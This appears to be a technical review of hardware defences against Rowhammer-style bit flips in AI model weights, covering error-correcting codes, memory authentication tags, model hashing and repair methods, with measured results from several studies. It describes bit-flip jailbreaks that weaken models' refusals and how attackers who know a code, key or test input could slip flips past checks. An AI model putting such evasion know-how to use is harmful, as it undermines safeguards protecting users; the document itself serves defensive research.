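An attacker who knows how the code works can try to put 13 errors into one codeword. Flipping sign bits alone cannot produce that many, so the attacker must flip two bits in at least one weight. Rahaman and colleagues simulated such an attacker on Qwen2 0.5B and measured perplexity after SANAI attempted a repair.

| Errors | Neighbouring weights | Scattered, key secret | Scattered, key known |
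|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 48.1 | 17.65 | 50.4 |
| 260 | 769 | 17.65 | 137 |
| 650 | 37,635 | 17.65 | 1,170 |
| 1,300 | 93,819 | 17.65 | 312,778 |

*Perplexity after attempted repair. The undamaged model's perplexity is 17.65, and higher is worse (Rahaman and colleagues).*

When each codeword held neighbouring weights, the attacker needed about 600 errors to do as much damage as 26 flips did to an unprotected model. With scattered weights and a secret key, no codeword had more than three errors, and SANAI repaired all the damage even after 1,300 errors.

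Rahaman and colleagues write that scattering still helps if the attacker has the key, because each broken codeword does less damage. Their results support this at 260 and 650 errors but not at 1,300, where an attacker with the key did more than three times as much damage as an attacker facing neighbouring weights. On Llama 3.2 1B, scattering with a known key was worse than no scattering at every error count for which they report both. The difference was small at 130 errors, but at 1,300 the perplexity was 48.7 with scattering and 23.0 without. The benefit of scattering therefore depends on keeping the key secret.

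They do not claim that the key gives a cryptographic guarantee. In their hardware design, a simple circuit generates the disguising bits from a secret starting value, and someone who saw enough of those bits could predict the rest. The circuit does not expose these bits directly. A small encryption circuit would close the gap but take up more space on the chip.

### Detecting errors on the way to the processor

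Rahaman and colleagues also designed a circuit that checks weights as the processor loads them. It uses a separate, weaker BCH code, which covers the top seven bits of each of 16 weights and stores one check bit in the lowest bit of 14 of them. In simulations on a small AI accelerator, the circuit caught all 70,192 single flips, added 0.41% to the chip's logic area and caused no delay. The circuit has to be built into a new chip, so operators cannot add it to the GPUs they already have.

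An alternative design was much less reliable. It caught every flip in the second-highest bit of a weight but none in the sign bit, where a flip changes the weight most. The first design detects any combination of up to four wrong bits in a codeword, including sign bits. Five or more can pass unnoticed if they turn one valid codeword into another.

The circuit only raises an alarm and leaves repair to software. The researchers also built versions that corrected errors immediately, but these miscorrected 44% to 47% of blocks that had one or two errors more than the code could handle. As with SECDED, this happens because many syndromes look repairable. Of this code's 16,384 syndromes, 8,001 (49%) correspond to single or double errors that it can correct. Correcting immediately would also need a buffer as large as the whole model.

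Stronger BCH codes miscorrect less often, because a smaller share of their syndromes match correctable error patterns. For random errors, the four-error-correcting code tested for the software repair miscorrected only 3% of blocks with five errors and flagged the other 97%.

### What SANAI leaves unprotected

Most of Rahaman and colleagues' tests assume that errors never reach the carriers. They argue this is realistic for Rowhammer, but GPUThor found so many vulnerable bits on the A6000 that any large layer could contain some. Errors in the carriers can damage the check bits and the carriers' own weights, which have no protection.

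In one test that allowed such errors, ResNet-18 kept 89.3% accuracy with 12% of the bits wrong, compared with 10.8% without protection. When the software placed the check bits in order instead of scattering them, accuracy was 78.8%. Even that is surprisingly high, since the formula predicts that about three in four codewords would fail at a 12% error rate if all their bits were exposed.

The language models did worse when errors could reach some of the check bits. In a test that stored the check bits where there were no errors, Qwen2.5 7B's perplexity stayed at 7.72 with 6% of the bits in the protected layers wrong. In the test of general knowledge, the model's score fell from 77.9% to 51.9%. Rahaman and colleagues attribute the difference to the software's placement of some check bits inside the protected layers in the second test.

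SANAI also doesn't work for INT4, the quantised format that took the fewest flips to jailbreak. Lower precision makes more layers sensitive, so the model needs more check bits but has less room for them. The researchers estimate that an INT8 model needs about 13% of its bits for check bits and has 62% available, while an INT4 model needs about 70% and has only 18% available. Guan and colleagues also noted that formats with fewer bits may have less room for check bits.

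The language-model tests left out the matrices that turn words into numbers at the start of the model and numbers back into words at the end. These matrices were given no bit flips, and no check bits or other protection. The error-correcting code covers only quantised weights, so the high-precision tensors need separate protection.

For jailbreaks, the biggest uncertainty is probably which layers to protect. When SANAI protected 10% or 20% of Llama 3 8B's weights, AttentionBreaker's ten flips all hit an unprotected layer, and the score stayed at 27.0%. At 30%, protection covered that layer and the repair was complete. On Qwen2 0.5B, ranking layers by the size of their weights left the attacked layer unprotected even at 40% coverage, whereas the gradient-based ranking covered it at 10%.

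The gradient-based ranking had an advantage in these tests because both it and the attack used general-knowledge questions. A jailbreak may target other layers. A defender could include harmful requests when ranking the layers, but Rahaman and colleagues measured only accuracy and perplexity, so their results don't show how well this would work.

Another option is to protect more layers with a weaker code. The light code needs 1.3 check bits per protected weight, so by the same calculation it could cover up to 79% of the weights instead of 41%. It corrects four errors per codeword instead of 12, but with a secret order, a few dozen flips are unlikely to put five errors into one codeword. Against a jailbreak, wider coverage would probably help more than surviving very high error rates.

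## What would hold against someone who knows the code, and what happens after an alarm?

A message authentication code (MAC) works even against an attacker who knows exactly how it is computed, as long as the key stays secret. Hardware or software computes this short tag from a block of data and the key, and nobody without the key can feasibly find the right tag for changed data. In simulations, processors that kept such tags in error-correcting memory ran less than 1% slower on average. Estimates of the slowdown for GPUs range from 2% to 17%, but these also include the effect of encryption.

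A MAC detects changes but doesn't repair them. A language model's weights stay the same while it runs, so the simplest repair is to reload them from a trusted copy. An attacker who can keep setting off the alarm can still cause outages.

### Codes and tags

An error-correcting code is guaranteed to work only up to a fixed number of errors. SECDED corrects one flip in a codeword and detects two, but anyone who knows the code can calculate which three flips it will miscorrect. A stronger code raises the number of flips an attacker needs, but the attacker can still calculate which ones will defeat it.

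A MAC has no such limit. If the tag has n bits, any change to the data passes the check with a probability of about

2⁻ⁿ

per try, whether it affects one bit or all of them. A try means that the attacker corrupts a block and the memory controller checks it. Secret random multipliers give a similar guarantee for matrix checksums. Fakhrzadehgan, Patt and colleagues (2022), in *SafeGuard*, considered using a cyclic redundancy check, a common error-detecting code without a key, but rejected it because an adversary could work out its pattern.

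Processors normally read memory in blocks of 64 bytes. A 64-bit tag takes 8 bytes, so tagging every block adds 8/64 = 12.5% to the memory, or 1 GB for an 8 GB model. A corrupted block passes the check with a probability of 2⁻⁶⁴, about one in 18 quintillion. If an attacker corrupted one block every 64 milliseconds, the usual refresh period, it would take about 37 billion years on average for one to pass.

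*SeDA* (2025) describes a scheme for AI accelerators in which the tag also covers the block's address and a version number, so the check fails if someone copies a valid block to another address or restores an older version. Protection against old versions adds substantial overhead because the hardware has to read several levels of further tags, according to *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026). Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues left this protection out. To recreate an older block, a remote attacker would have to flip many exact bits in both the data and the tag, which they consider impractical with Rowhammer.

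### Fitting the tag into error-correcting memory

Intel's SGX, which protects a small region of memory, stores its tags separately from the data, so each access to a block needs a second access for the tag. When Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues simulated this arrangement for the whole memory, programs ran 18.7% slower on average.

SafeGuard avoids the second access by using the existing check bits differently. A server module has 64 check bits for every 64-byte block. SECDED splits them into eight groups of eight, and each group can correct one flip in an 8-byte word. SafeGuard corrects only one flip in the whole block, which takes 10 bits. It uses another 8 bits to repair errors from a faulty data pin and the remaining 46 to hold the tag.

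When the processor reads a block, the memory controller recalculates the tag. If it doesn't match, the controller tries to repair a single flip and checks again. If that fails, it tries a repair for each of the 64 possible pins in turn. The processor receives repaired data only if the tag matches. Otherwise, the controller reports an uncorrectable error. Three flips that lead SECDED to change a fourth bit would therefore still set off an alarm.

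*CSI:Rowhammer* (Juffinger, Lamster and colleagues, 2023) divides the same 64 bits into a 56-bit tag and 8 parity bits. The parity bits narrow down where the flips are, and the controller finds a single flip by trying possible positions until the tag matches.

| Design | Tag | Extra memory | Average slowdown | Worst slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tags, as in SGX | 64 bits per 64 bytes | 12.5% | 18.7% | not given |
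| SafeGuard | 46 bits per 64 bytes | none | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| CSI:Rowhammer, DDR4 | 56 bits per 64 bytes | none | 0.74% | 4.24% |
| CSI:Rowhammer, DDR5 | 56 bits per 32 bytes | none | 0.67% | 3.28% |

*Simulated costs compared with ordinary error-correcting memory (Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues; Juffinger and colleagues). The two groups used different simulators and test programs.*

Neither group tested a language model. The low figures also depend on fast circuits. SafeGuard's slowdown rose to 5.8% when Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues assumed that computing a tag took 80 processor cycles instead of 8.

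Both designs create a new key at each start-up and keep it inside the processor, so a program that can read all of the memory won't find it. However, the controller computes a valid tag for every ordinary write, so the tags wouldn't protect weights from a program that had gained permission to overwrite them, as in the GPUBreach attack. They could stop such an attack only at its first step, by detecting the flips in the page tables.

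SafeGuard also gives up some ability to repair. If two words in a block have one flip each, SECDED repairs both, but SafeGuard can only report an error. This rarely happens by accident. Even with 100 times the normal rate of single-bit faults, Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues expect it about once in 2,500 years in a 64 GB memory. An attack causes it much more often. GPUThor produced 14,311 flips per bank on an A6000. If that many flips were placed at random, about 49 blocks would contain two flips with 64-byte blocks, compared with 12 with 16-byte blocks. A tag on the larger block catches errors that SECDED would miss, but some errors that SECDED could repair become interruptions.

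### What chipkill adds

Chipkill is a code that can correct the errors caused by the failure of a whole memory chip. In a typical module, 18 chips each supply 4 bits per transfer. Sixteen of the chips hold data and two hold check bits. The code treats the 4 bits from one chip as a single symbol. It corrects any errors in one symbol and detects errors in two, so unlike SECDED it can correct four flips from the same chip.

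Chipkill's guarantee doesn't cover flips in three or more chips, and Rowhammer flips aren't confined to one chip. *Uncovering In-DRAM RowHammer Protection Mechanisms* (2021) reports three to seven flips in single 8-byte words, spread over different chips, on modules from all three manufacturers tested. It estimates that a code of the same family would need at least seven check symbols to detect seven flips and correct half of them. *RowPress* (2023), a study of a related disturbance effect, found up to 25 flips in one 8-byte word. Chipkill therefore defends against accidents better than SECDED, but an attacker can still calculate which flips will pass the check. Chipkill is also impractical on GPUs.

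SafeGuard has a version for chipkill modules. One check chip holds a 32-bit tag, and the other holds parity across the chips, which lets the controller rebuild any one chip's data. To find the faulty chip, the controller rebuilds each chip's data in turn until the tag matches.

This version revealed a weakness in short tags. A permanently failed chip corrupts every read, and each read gives the wrong data another one-in-4-billion chance of matching the tag. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues calculated that this would cause silent data corruption in less than a minute on average. Their solution is to rebuild the failed chip's data before checking the tag.

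### How many tries an attacker gets

The same calculation applies to deliberate flips. If an attacker corrupts one block every 64 milliseconds, Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues expect a 46-bit tag to last more than 1,000 years before it misses a change. A 32-bit tag would last about nine years, or six months if the controller tries every chip after each error, because each attempted repair is another chance for wrong data to match the tag. These estimates assume that nobody reacts to the alarms.

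Shorter tags are already in commercial use. *SecDDR* (2022) reports that Intel's TDX, which protects virtual machines, stores tags and error-correcting bits together in the check chips. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues report that these tags have 28 bits. An attacker making one try every 64 milliseconds would get a change past a 28-bit tag after about 200 days on average.

Repairing many flips by trial and error also weakens the tag's protection. For 32 bytes of data, Juffinger and colleagues estimate that software could find five flips in less than 300 milliseconds. Finding eight would take trillions of attempts and about 5.4 to 6.7 hours, depending on the processor. In the worst eight-flip case, the search has a 0.016% chance of accepting the wrong data, which is far higher than the chance that a single corrupted block would pass.

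### Tags in GPU memory

Protecting memory slows GPUs more because their programs need so much bandwidth. Yuan and Solihin describe changes that cut the average slowdown from 59.22% to 16.84%. With encryption alone, it fell from 29.53% to 5.18%, so checking for changes accounts for much of the remaining slowdown. Yuan (2023), in *Bandwidth-Efficient Secure Memory Designs for GPUs*, later reported an average overhead of 2.01% for a design that compresses data to make room for the tags, or 2.83% when the tags are stored in error-correcting chips.

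Encryption alone can't replace a tag. Horvath and colleagues used electromagnetic pulses to weaken models' refusals on small NVIDIA computers, even though those computers encrypt their memory.

SafeGuard's layout would not fit an A6000 unchanged. The card appears to have half as many check bits as a server module, or 32 for each 64-byte block. Correcting single flips would use 10 of these, leaving 22 for a tag, which would miss about one change in 4 million. If an attacker caused one uncorrectable error an hour, as GPUThor did, and each counted as one attempt to get past the tag, the first miss would take about 480 years on average. Attacks that caused errors more often would shorten this time proportionally.

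Language models have an advantage here because the processor reads their weights in large blocks and in a predictable order. One 8-byte tag for every 4,096 bytes of weights would take only 0.2% more memory. The processor would have to read a whole block before it could confirm any of it, but it has to read those weights anyway. *SeDA* uses this regularity in its design for AI accelerators. It chooses a block size to suit each layer, and adds a tag for each layer and one for the whole model.

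### Preventing flips in the memory chip

Another approach is to refresh threatened rows before their bits flip. Refresh management, a DDR5 command, gives the memory chip time to do this after a set number of accesses to a bank. Per-row activation counting, which the DDR5 standard added in April 2024, keeps a counter for every row, and the chip requests time for refreshes when a counter nears its limit. In simulations by Canpolat and colleagues, per-row counting slowed programs by 9.7% on average at limits suited to current chips, and by 81.2% if rows could withstand only 20 accesses. Their own design cut the 9.7% slowdown to less than 0.1%. Memory already in servers may lack these features even though they are in the standard, and the Phoenix attack flipped bits on every DDR5 device that its developers tested. Lin and colleagues recommend both methods for GPUs, and suggest that refresh management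 in some GDDR6X chips may help explain why their attack failed on certain cards. They add that the overheads of such defences on GPUs haven't been studied.

### Hashing the whole model

Operators can check the whole model without waiting for new hardware. A program can compute a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that practically no other set of weights shares, and compare it with a hash taken when the model was known to be correct. The hash needs no secret key, but the correct value must be stored safely, like a reference checksum. That stored value stays the same when a program overwrites the weights, so the comparison also detects ordinary writes, which tags in the memory controller accept.

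*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes hashing on the GPU, where thousands of units can work in parallel and the weights don't have to move to another processor. Reading an 8 GB model on an A6000 takes about 10 milliseconds, as with a checksum scan, and the scan takes longer if hashing is slower than reading.

The main weakness, as with any periodic check, is the time between scans.

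| Time between scans | Share of GPU time | Tokens per conversation before the next scan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 10% | about 9 |
| 1 second | 1% | about 95 |
| 1 minute | 0.02% | about 5,800 |

*Best case for an 8 GB model on an A6000, if hashing is as fast as reading and the model reads all its weights once per token.*

An attacker could get a paragraph of a harmful answer between scans if they run every second, and several complete answers if they run every minute. Flips normally stay in place until a reload, so a service could prevent this by holding back each answer until the next scan has passed, though users would wait longer for the text.

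The scanning program also needs protection, because an attacker who can alter a mathematics library, as in GPUBreach, could alter the scanner too. The proposal for GPU hashing would use Intel TDX as its root of trust. Juffinger and colleagues protected their repair program by putting it in a small memory inside the processor, which Rowhammer can't reach.

### Correct, recompute, reload or stop

Error-correcting hardware can repair a few flips immediately, but only a separate check shows whether the repair is right. SafeGuard and CSI:Rowhammer make this check by comparing the repaired data with a stored tag, which SECDED lacks.

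Repeating a calculation helps if the arithmetic went wrong, but not if a weight has changed, because the multiplication then gives the same wrong column sums again. A second, identical mismatch with a reference checksum therefore suggests that the fault is in the weights.

Reloading the data from a clean copy repairs any number of flips. CSI:Rowhammer does this when the data in memory is an unchanged copy of a file on disk, and searches for the wrong bits only when no such file exists. A model's weights are this kind of data, although a GPU would need its own software to fetch them. Separate tags for each block make the repair quicker, because a failed tag shows which block to reload. With one tag per 4,096 bytes, the operator reloads only 4 KB instead of the whole model.

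After reloading the weights, the service should also discard the intermediate values stored for ongoing conversations, because they may have been computed with the altered weights. The vulnerable memory cells also remain, and Rowhammer tends to flip the same ones again. After repairing data by search, CSI:Rowhammer moves it to another part of the memory. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues suggest restarting the program, moving it to another machine or rebooting the server.

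If none of this works, the service has to stop. Stopping prevents harmful answers but gives the attacker an outage, which GPUThor caused about once an hour on an A6000. Juffinger and colleagues' *MemGuard* periodically checks the whole memory and returns to an earlier saved state after an error. In an extreme case they describe, frequent flips would keep it from ever reaching the next saved state. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues accept the risk of outages because the alternative is silent corruption, and point out that repeated alarms can help an operator find the malicious program.

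Some GPUs in NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation can take more damage before they fail. According to Lin and colleagues, these GPUs can replace a whole memory channel after repeated failures to replace a row. This slows an attack but doesn't prevent it.

A customer who rents the machine may never see its error-correction alarms. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) proposes reporting these alarms, along with other evidence of memory attacks, to a remote verifier.

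### Repairing a model without a clean copy

Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, looked for ways to repair a language model when only the damaged version is available. A language model consists of a series of blocks, each of which adds its result to the values passing through. The method multiplies one block's contribution by a factor α:

output = input + α × contribution

The method scales each block's contribution by eight factors from 0.6 to 1.4 and measures how much the model's errors on general-knowledge questions change. Small adjustments to a healthy block have little effect. If a flip has made a block's contribution badly wrong, increasing that contribution makes the model much worse and reducing it helps, so the damaged block stands out.

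Karamat and colleagues flipped one chosen bit at a time in an INT8 version of Llama 3.2 3B, in four blocks, and repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B. The method found the damaged block in all eight cases. It also found two damaged blocks at once in the smaller model, and raised no false alarms on an undamaged copy. They repaired the model by removing the damaged block's contribution entirely.

| Model | Before the flip | After the flip | After the repair |
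|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.0% | 3.2% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.0% | 3.9% | 56.0% |

*Accuracy on a general-knowledge test (Karamat and colleagues).*

These flips ruined the models, which made the damaged blocks easy to find. A jailbreak that leaves general knowledge almost unchanged might not make any block stand out. Questions that test refusals could reveal more, but a healthy block that matters for refusals might look damaged too. Removing a block could also weaken refusals further. Karamat and colleagues measured only accuracy and prediction error, so their results don't show whether this happens.

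They also tested a method that runs the damaged model and a clean copy on the same inputs and finds the first block where their intermediate values differ by more than normal numerical noise. It then compares hashes of the weight matrices in that block, and compares individual weights only where the hashes differ. For a model with 16 blocks, this takes about 17 million comparisons instead of 1.9 billion. Replacing the damaged weights restored the original accuracy in every case.

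Karamat and colleagues argue that reloading a whole model is often impractical because storage and networks are slow, and that the saved copy may itself contain errors. Both are good reasons to check the copy and reload only what has changed. But an operator who had stored a hash of each matrix in advance could find the damaged one without comparing the two models' behaviour, and would also catch flips that have no visible effect on the test inputs.

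Karamat and colleagues raise a similar concern about LM-Fix, an earlier system that runs one fixed test input through a model and compares the result with a stored one. LM-Fix misses flips that barely change the result, and an attacker who knows the test input could choose flips that leave the result unchanged. When it does detect damage, LM-Fix can rebuild the weights from spare data that takes up to 5% more memory.
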